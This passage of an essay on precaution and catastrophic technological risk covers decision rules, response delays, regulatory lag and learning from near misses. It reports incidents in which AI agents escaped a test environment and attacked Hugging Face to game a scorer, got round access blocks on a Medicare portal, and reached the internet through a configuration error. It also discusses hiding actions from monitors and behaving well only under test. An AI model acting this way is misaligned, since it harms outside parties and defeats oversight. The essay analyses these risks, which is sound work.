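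The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Taleb and colleagues criticise for trusting nature too little, accepts a more limited form of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For climate change, they might cut some emissions now so that a later government could still avoid the worst warming. His second principle, for catastrophes, calls for special precautions against the worst case. People often fail to grasp how bad a catastrophic loss would be, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits decades later.

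Sunstein's rule is easier to combine with trial and error than the other two. It requires people to pay something to avoid irreversible harm, but it also lets them decide that a precaution costs too much.

### Inaction can be irreversible too

A rule against irreversible harm seems to rule out both acting and not acting when both would cause such harm. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children every year, and half of them die within twelve months. "Golden rice", a crop engineered to supply the vitamin, might save some of them. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where a government can regret either the money it sank into cutting emissions or the warming it failed to prevent.

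Taleb and colleagues compare the argument that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that people can get vitamin A from fortified food. Pointing to an alternative is a good reply if the alternative reaches the people who need it, but children still go blind from vitamin A deficiency decades after governments began handing out supplements.

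A better reply is that a government can end a mistaken delay of golden rice, though it can't undo the children's deaths the delay caused, whereas nobody could correct an irrecoverable failure. This is a reason to give irrecoverable failure much more weight than other permanent harms, but not to ignore those deaths.

The reply doesn't help if delay itself raises the chance of an irrecoverable failure. Suppose that without advanced AI humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year from wars and engineered diseases, and that a safe AI system would remove that risk. Launching an AI system today would carry a 10 per cent chance of ruin, leaving a 90 per cent chance of survival. If ten more years of research halved the launch risk, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would be 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the chance would be 0.99 ×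 0.9, or about 89 per cent, which is slightly worse than launching today.

With these numbers, a year of delay is worthwhile if research during it lowers the risk of launching by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold would be higher if background dangers were greater or if the halt might become a permanent tyranny. Jonas's rule cannot settle such a case, because there are bad forecasts on both sides and he allowed people to take extreme risks to prevent the greatest evil. He also considered whether an autocratic government might be better at imposing the sacrifices he thought necessary, but anyone who took the worse forecast seriously would have to fear that government too.

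### Tiny chances of vast losses

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, any action with some chance of causing it seems impermissible, and someone can always invent a story in which a trivial action does so. Worse, infinite losses make it impossible to prefer the safer option. A 10 per cent chance of an infinite loss and a one-in-a-million chance of it have the same expected value, minus infinity. Since every course of action carries some chance of ruin, expected value cannot justify choosing any of them, including the most cautious.

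Taleb and colleagues answer the story about the nose by arguing that the Earth has come through trillions of small disturbances, so people can treat the risk from another one as practically zero. Physicists argued similarly when some people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the planet, pointing out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise, but astronomers can see that a great many stars have survived the same bombardment.

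There is no such natural record for superintelligent AI or mirror bacteria. For these, it helps to separate the level of risk that warrants investigation from the level that warrants a ban. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) is mainly about when to investigate. Price, a philosopher who formerly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing worries about extinction from AI as fearmongering, when leading researchers shared them and the journal had no comparable expertise on the other side. Because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is so harmful, he argues, those who want to dismiss it should carry the heavier burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial.

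Price also tentatively suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With eight billion people alive, that chance of extinction would still amount to 800 expected deaths. A developer would need about 30 million independent tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system met the limit. Making the limit a condition for permission would therefore rule out superintelligence for the foreseeable future, but using it to justify spending on research into the danger would be a modest step.

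Very low risk estimates also deserve suspicion. Price recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An official told that a new technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation should therefore ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

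The possibility that a safety calculation is wrong cannot be enough to forbid an action, because any calculation could be wrong. People who want to forbid an action should have to describe a plausible way for it to cause ruin and explain why existing evidence doesn't rule that out. The fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the air met this standard in 1942, but physicists answered it with calculations well before the first test in 1945.

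### Deciding without probabilities

The option value calculation started from a 0.8 probability of success, but nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence. Measuring that probability would require running many similar projects, which is impossible if the first failure is final.

People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability of failure, as long as they agree on whether it is above or below a threshold. In the example with the conclusive test, waiting is better than acting whenever the chance of failure is above about 3 per cent, so an optimist who puts it at 5 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 90 should both wait. If the project can be withdrawn at a loss of 20, acting now is better as long as the chance of failure is below one third.

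This method works less well if the two sides disagree about what waiting would teach. According to the OECD chapter, delay brings no gain if nobody can learn what is still unknown. Those who want a halt therefore have to explain what research would happen during it and how the results could change anyone's mind. Developers who want to continue have to explain what they would learn from the next system that they couldn't learn from their existing ones.

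Taleb and colleagues argue that greater uncertainty calls for more caution. They write that someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policy, because uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely and no good surprise can make up for ruin. The argument holds if the uncertainty leaves the average forecast unchanged and ruin lies at one end of the range. It doesn't hold for a single trial when only the chance of ruin is uncertain. If that chance is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent, the decision should be the same as if it were known to be 10 per cent.

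The effects of precautions are also uncertain. Taleb and colleagues warn that a measure meant to prevent ruin may create a new danger to the whole system, so they would rather stop the activity that causes the threat than add something new to counter it. By that reasoning, a government could more easily justify stopping a dangerous training run than building Bostrom's system of universal surveillance.

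Another rule for decisions without probabilities, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It gives a clear answer when one option could end in extinction and the other could not. But it ignores likelihood, so following it would mean giving up any benefit to avoid even the faintest possibility of disaster. It also fails when every option has the same worst outcome. If humanity might die out with or without superintelligence, maximin provides no basis for choosing between the two paths, although one may be far more dangerous.

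### What remains of the principle

These objections defeat any rule that forbids every chance of ruin, but they don't defeat a conditional rule. If someone can describe a credible way for an action to cause an irrecoverable failure, those who want to act should have to show that the best available delay or smaller trial would not reduce the total chance of such a failure. That total must include the dangers of waiting and of any later trials the action would lead to. If a further reduction is possible but tiny, a government may weigh it against the lives and knowledge that would be lost by delaying.

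The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, as Price and Taleb do, because a mistaken delay can usually be corrected later. It does not require near-certainty of safety, which might be impossible to get. It also assumes that people can end the delay, so a permanent ban or a halt without public review would need a much stronger justification.

Even when waiting would teach researchers nothing more, the remaining risk may be too high. If they still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, the rule would not oblige anyone to go ahead. Jonas's objection to gambling with other people's lives is strongest here, because the developer would collect much of the benefit while everyone shared the danger. A government would have to judge whether the dangers of doing without the technology were as great as those of building it.

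None of this applies to a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice, because its developer can release it and correct the faults. The gene-splicing biologists of the 1970s met the standard fairly well, since they postponed their riskiest experiments. A company about to run a system that might overpower humanity would not meet it if another year of research could cut the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 4, unless the delay would add at least one percentage point of risk of irrecoverable harm from other causes.

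## When errors spread faster than institutions respond

A government that decides a trial is worth the risk still needs its response delay, *D*, to be shorter than *R*, the time the harm takes to become irreversible. If a harm grows at a steady rate, *R* is easy to calculate.

### Counting the doublings

As an illustration, suppose a harm doubles every *d* days and becomes unrecoverable at *M* times its starting size. It reaches that size after log<sub>2</sub>(*M*) doublings, so people can correct it in time only if the number of days they need, *D*, is less than *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*M*). No real harm follows this model exactly.

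If *M* is 1,000, institutions have about ten doublings to respond. That is 300 days if the harm doubles every 30 days, but only ten days if it doubles daily. A law that takes two years to pass and take effect would be in time only if the harm took more than about 73 days to double.

When harm grows this way, being able to absorb more of it adds little time to respond. A country that could survive a millionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one would have twenty doublings instead of ten. It could gain as much time by halving the speed at which the harm spread. This is a problem for Wildavsky's advice to rely on resilience, at least for harms that multiply. Late detection also reduces the time left to respond. If nobody notices the harm until it is 100 times its starting size, more than six of the ten doublings have already passed.

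Real harms grow less regularly. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a fraud may grow only as fast as the fraudster can work. Putting the published doubling times for AI capability into this formula would also be a mistake. Researchers measure, for example, how long a task a model can complete on its own, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long does not do twice as much harm. The harm also depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and who is monitoring them. Harm might stay close to zero through many doublings of capability and then jump.

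The response delay is the time people take to detect the harm, attribute it to a cause, decide what to do and then do it. Because these times add up, speeding up one step helps little if most of the delay is in another. For example, being able to pass a law overnight gains almost nothing if the failure goes unnoticed for two months. Three incidents in 2026 involving AI agents run by OpenAI give some idea of how long each step takes.

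### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models without the safeguards it uses in its products. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, the hacking lasted from 9 to 13 July, and one of the agents had been in the company's systems for about two and a half days before the main attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible.

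At first, OpenAI did not know who the attackers were either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence the next day that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

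Hugging Face stopped the attack about four days after the hacking began, while OpenAI took eleven days to find out that it was responsible. If the harm had doubled daily from 9 July, it would have reached 16 times its starting size when Hugging Face stopped the attack, and about 2,000 times if it had kept doubling until OpenAI found out.

The actual harm was limited, but participation in the attack spread quickly. Within hours of one agent finding a way to get at Hugging Face's files, hundreds of others were using it. If the number rose from one to 256 in a day, it doubled every three hours, and at that rate it would have reached about 1,000 after 30 hours. It could not have kept doubling, because there were not enough agents. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in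 the attack.

The activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

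It took longer to establish why the hacking happened than who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who believed the first explanation might hide the answers better, which would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer. METR and Redwood published their explanation on 26 August, 48 days after the hacking began, and OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

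OpenAI acted sooner than that. Straight after the incident it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored them one at a time under tighter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). (Astra was its next major model, which had played no part in the attack.)

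### The Medicare portal

By the time of the July attack, OpenAI had overlooked another failure for several weeks. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got round the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

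Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, but the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

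The prime minister's office learned of the breach 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Under the thousandfold assumption, a 93-day delay would be too long for any harm that doubled in less than about nine days.

Slow reporting also occurs outside OpenAI and the AI industry. Services Australia had to notify the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven years. It took 50 days or more to do so for 117 of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Reporting a failure usually invites blame, so an organisation has a reason to be thorough before it writes. Reluctance slowed the response to the poll tax in much the same way.

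OpenAI later admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the 29 days between discovering the breach and reporting it, but not the 55 days before that, when the breach went unnoticed.

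OpenAI's process for publishing its own failures also allowed for delay. On 16 September it released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests the breach was left out because cases affecting outsiders go on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track". It makes sense to delay publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the owner privately.

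### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models. Some reports, such as Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead linked the pause to what OpenAI's agents had done on American government websites during the summer. OpenAI had announced the pause only hours after saying it was investigating those incidents. The dates fit the September incident better. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on 20 September, several days before the announcement.

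OpenAI used the pause in training to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, some through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily take while hiding their actions from its monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Its maintainers had fixed it in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users stayed exposed for months.

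OpenAI responded much faster in September than in July. It took eleven days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it stopped training on the day of the September escape. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because by September OpenAI was looking for this sort of behaviour and the escape was much smaller. The failure also recurred. OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet on 18 August, and a model got past them within five weeks.

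Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much OpenAI has corrected. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a trial review of its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. Evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposed, could check such repairs before training restarts.

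Private organisations did nearly all of the correcting. Hugging Face stopped the July attack, OpenAI found the Medicare breach and contained the September escape, and METR and Redwood worked out why the agents had attacked. Services Australia repaired its portal after OpenAI reported the weakness. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those affected had therefore probably relied on OpenAI to discover it.

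### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028.

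American states have moved faster. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. On the thousandfold assumption, that delay of almost 19 months would be short enough for a harm that took at least 57 days to double. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord took far less time to arrange, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

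A law that took years to make can still produce quick responses once it is in force. New York's law will require developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. The delay in making a law therefore matters most for the first failures of a new kind, which happen before the law exists. Legislators can use those failures to speed up later responses only if the failures are survivable.

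Scholars described this lag long before AI. The American sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag" in 1922. One of his examples was workers' compensation, which most American states introduced only after 1910, decades after factory machinery had made serious accidents common. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, later wrote about the "pacing problem". He thought the lag was growing because technology was changing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adapt.

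The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objected in 2007 that describing law and technology as being in a race lumps together several different problems. Sometimes a new technology needs a new law. In other cases an existing law applies but judges are unsure how, or its wording covers too much or too little. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence under existing law. California already requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines such incidents so narrowly that a breach of a statistics portal in which nobody was hurt would probably not count. Amending a definition is usually quicker than writing a new law, so part of the delay comes from lawmakers not knowing which problem they face.

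### Why democracies are slow

Much of the delay in making laws serves a purpose. The agencies and pressure groups that Lindblom relied on to catch officials' oversights need time to find out what is planned. The political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued in a 1997 essay that democratic politics needs an unhurried pace because people with different interests have to listen to one another, but that the economy and popular culture keep speeding up.

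In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman, another American political theorist, described a traditional division of government in which legislators make general rules for the future, judges rule on past events and the executive deals with the present. He argued that when events speed up, rules go out of date sooner and more decisions seem urgent, so power drifts to presidents and ministers even if nobody sets out to seize it. For catastrophic risks, this is a second problem with speed, because even when the executive acts in time, fewer people have had a chance to point out its mistakes.

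Legislators openly accept this drawback when they grant emergency powers. A minister might, for instance, be able to order a company to stop a training run within hours and explain the reasons to parliament afterwards. This speeds up the decision, but it would have saved little time in the Medicare case, where most of the delay came before the government knew it had a decision to make. Emergency powers would help more when people can see a harm growing.

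Emergency powers are also easier to start than to end. Under a 1976 American law, national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since, so the annual expiry date has done little to restrain them. After the September 2001 attacks, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger restraint. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of legislators could then extend its powers for about two months. Further extensions would need majorities of 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. At 80 per cent, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. For an AI halt, this rule would guard well against permanent rule by decree, but it could also let a small minority restart a dangerous project.

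### Deciding in advance

People can also deliberate before an emergency. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the American scholar Elaine Scarry rejected the idea that a crisis leaves no time for thought. Someone who gives cardiopulmonary resuscitation acts within seconds, but follows a procedure that doctors developed, tested and taught beforehand.

OpenAI adopted a procedure of this kind after the July attack. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both deadlines are met, the response takes about an hour. On the thousandfold assumption, that would be fast enough for a harm that doubled every six minutes.

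The rule also requires a run to stop unless someone shows that it is safe, so it stops when staff are unsure. Normally, a run would continue until someone showed that it was dangerous. But the hour starts only when the monitors detect something, and a weakness of the kind METR and Redwood found could prevent that.

Stock exchanges have much longer experience with automatic triggers. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced rules that suspend all trading when prices fall too far in a day. A 7 per cent fall in the main index now stops trading for 15 minutes. China copied the idea in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, because traders who saw a halt coming had rushed to sell before it began, which drove prices down faster. An AI company that knew a certain test result would stop its work might similarly hurry to finish a run before the test, or avoid the test.

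A trigger allows more deliberation than an emergency power because people can debate it for as long as they like beforehand. But they must do so without knowing the circumstances in which it will operate, so a rule that nobody may override will sometimes require the wrong action. If people can override the rule, they will be under the most pressure to do so when stopping is expensive. Anthropic removed its trigger before ever having to use it. OpenAI's may last longer because it covers individual runs, which cost much less to stop than a company's whole programme.

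### Letting machines respond

Defenders can save still more time by letting software detect and respond to attacks without waiting for a person. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitoring already starts with a program that checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

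The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that during the July attack, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team instead used a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models without those filters, but other companies may not find out that they need such access until an attack is under way.

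Automated defences can also spread errors. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after only 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart and technicians had to repair them one by one, so some airlines were still cancelling flights days later. Security companies send out updates quickly because attacks spread quickly. Releasing updates in stages, as many now do, catches more mistakes but leaves some customers unprotected for longer.

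When a program makes a decision in a fraction of a second, the public can only debate its instructions beforehand and examine the records afterwards. That may be enough when the program stops a computing job, because someone can restart the job if the alarm was false. It is a weaker safeguard when the response is irreversible, such as a counter-attack on another country's network. An automated defence could also fail if the monitoring systems share a fault with the systems they monitor.

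### Slowing the technology

Slowing AI development is the only one of these replies that gives everyone more time to think. If a law took two years to pass and a new generation of systems arrived every six months, the law would come into force four generations after the systems that prompted it. If new generations arrived every two years, it would be only one generation behind. A slowdown gives people longer to learn from one generation's failures before the next arrives, though it does not slow the growth of a harm already under way.

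OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was perhaps the first time a leading AI company had done so for that reason. OpenAI began releasing the model four weeks later. It also shelved the planned public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the largest AI companies had all signed a public letter in favour of "pacing" by August 2026, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might have required a pause like OpenAI's.

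OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which was long enough for engineers to repair and test systems but too short for a legislature to hold hearings or pass a law. The company decided when to stop and when it was ready to continue, and it expects that more pauses will be necessary. As long as pauses are this short, only the companies' own staff and a few invited outsiders will be able to make much use of them.

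A slowdown that lasted for years would allow much more public debate once it had begun, so deliberation would suffer mainly at the start. A government that waits for a full debate may slow development too late, but one that acts first makes a very large decision with little scrutiny. A government could reduce this problem by starting with a short pause that lapses unless legislators vote to extend it. The companies' pauses show that stopping for a few weeks is technically feasible, but it is far easier to arrange for one company to stop its own training than for all of them to stop together.

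## Whether lessons from small failures carry over to large ones

A pause gives people time to study the failures they have survived. How much this protects them depends on how well the lessons apply to more dangerous trials. The same problem arises when nothing has gone wrong, because people then have to decide how much a clean record proves about those trials.

### What 300 safe trials prove

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives roughly 3/*n* as the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no failures. A record of 300 trials without a failure therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

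The results of 300 past trials are evidence about the next one only if it is like them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that new conditions will expose a fault the tests could not reveal, and that such a fault would cause a failure half the time. The next trial then has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing, however many of the old tests the system has passed. NASA had this problem with Mars Observer.

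Running a system on a larger scale can also make a rare fault almost certain to occur. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has a 74 per cent chance of staying hidden through 300 tests. If a company then runs the system a million times, the fault will appear about 1,000 times. Companies discover many ordinary faults this way, but they cannot rely on it when a single failure would be irrecoverable.

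If the system can recognise a test and always behaves well when it does, only the tests it fails to recognise count as evidence. If it recognises 90 per cent of 300 tests, 30 informative ones remain, and a clean record supports a failure rate below about 10 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, three remain, and the limit rises to 63 per cent. The developer could make up for this by running 100 times as many tests, but no number would be enough if the system recognised them all.

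### Accidents that nobody could have rehearsed

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island accident and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, thought that some technologies would keep producing serious accidents however much people learned from earlier ones. These technologies were interactively complex, meaning that their parts could affect one another in ways that designers had not foreseen and operators could not quickly understand. They were also tightly coupled, meaning that one event followed another too fast for anyone to step in. The hundreds of AI agents that, within hours, copied one another's method of attacking Hugging Face had both features.

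A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 sets of three. After an accident, engineers can fix the combination that caused it, but most of the others remain untried. Their repairs also add new parts. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit had added metal plates late on as an extra safety measure. In October 1966 a loose plate blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

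According to Psychological Safety's *Normal Accidents* (2023), a newsletter about Perrow's book, he effectively predicted the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. That is generous, because he expected serious reactor accidents in general, and Chernobyl's reactor had design faults specific to its type. Perrow also wanted tight restrictions on gene splicing, which has gone much better than he feared.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations doing dangerous work had so few accidents. *The Opposite of Complacent* (Luce, 2019) names one of them, Karlene Roberts, as an expert whom investigators now call in after disasters. She and her colleagues spent time with air traffic controllers and aboard navy aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, let junior staff stop an operation,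 and rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on a carrier's flight deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. His officers diverted the planes in the air until the crew found the tool, and then commended him.

The two theories are hard to test against each other. If an organisation goes decades without an accident, Perrow's followers can say that it has not run for long enough, and if it then has one, the Berkeley school can say that it was never highly reliable. But a carrier's crew handles thousands of similar landings, and a bad one usually destroys at most one aircraft. The Berkeley research therefore shows that people can make a familiar and dangerous activity very safe through practice. It gives much less reason to expect success at something nobody has done before.

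### What the military learned from nuclear accidents

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because the worst accident would have been a war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the American military's record. No weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found many near misses, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis.

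On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the take-off alarm instead. Pilots were about to leave in fighters armed with nuclear missiles when an officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had confused a satellite that came into view with the simulated attack on a tape they were running. In November 1979 the same mistake became possible at the country's main warning centre, when a training program briefly displayed a massive Soviet attack. The military then moved such testing to a separate site, but seven months later a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, produced more false warnings.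 Each remedy dealt with the cause of the last failure, and the people who needed the 1962 lesson in 1979 had not received it.

The military did learn some lessons well. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on alert. Designers later fitted many warheads with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. But Sagan thought officials had missed a further danger in the Greenland crash. The bomber's crew had been watching an early-warning radar station so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If the plane's bombs had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

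Lessons from small failures seem more likely to carry over when the conditions of a large failure can be tested. Engineers could drop, burn and shoot at a warhead's components, so they had good evidence about how it would behave in a crash. Nobody could rehearse how the whole warning system and its commanders would behave in a real crisis. Officers also had reasons to play down mistakes, and secrecy kept many lessons within one unit. An AI developer can repeatedly test whether a filter blocks a dangerous request, but it can't test in the same way what thousands of capable agents would do if they had a real chance to take control.

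### Near misses that make people bolder

An organisation can learn the wrong lesson from a near miss by counting it as a success. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had succeeded, and both differently from the one who had failed.

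Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group did not see a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who saw it chose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Giving decision-makers an accurate probability of failure may therefore not be enough to keep them careful. A little extra confidence may be reasonable after a run of good outcomes, but five missions without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 45 per cent.

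NASA had made this mistake with real shuttles. Foam often broke off the fuel tank during launch, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem because the shuttles kept coming home. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.

Some near misses make people complacent and others prompt them to act, according to Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People who hear only that a hurricane spared their street may feel safer, but they are more likely to prepare if they hear that a falling tree nearly killed a neighbour. Similarly, a company reporting an AI incident can stress that the harm was limited or explain how it could have been much worse.

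Leaders can also make a difference, as the Berkeley researchers thought. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognised near misses more often when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

People also have to report what they notice. Workload and fear lead hospital staff to report fewer incidents of every kind, and *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* explains that reports of near misses fall more than reports of actual harm. Airlines learned how dangerous unshared warnings can be in December 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain.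 United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system through which any American pilot could report such mistakes. The system helped because the same mistake could recur on thousands of similar flights. AI developers can expect the same benefit for faults that recur in similar systems.

### The failures missing from the record

Nobody is left to record a failure that kills everyone. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that survivors' records therefore understate the risk of such failures. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

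Imagine 100 planets with intelligent life. Half suffer a certain kind of catastrophe, and intelligent life survives on only one in ten of those. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, five of which have had the catastrophe. Historians surveying those 55 planets would put the rate at about 9 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, they would find no cases, whatever the true rate was.

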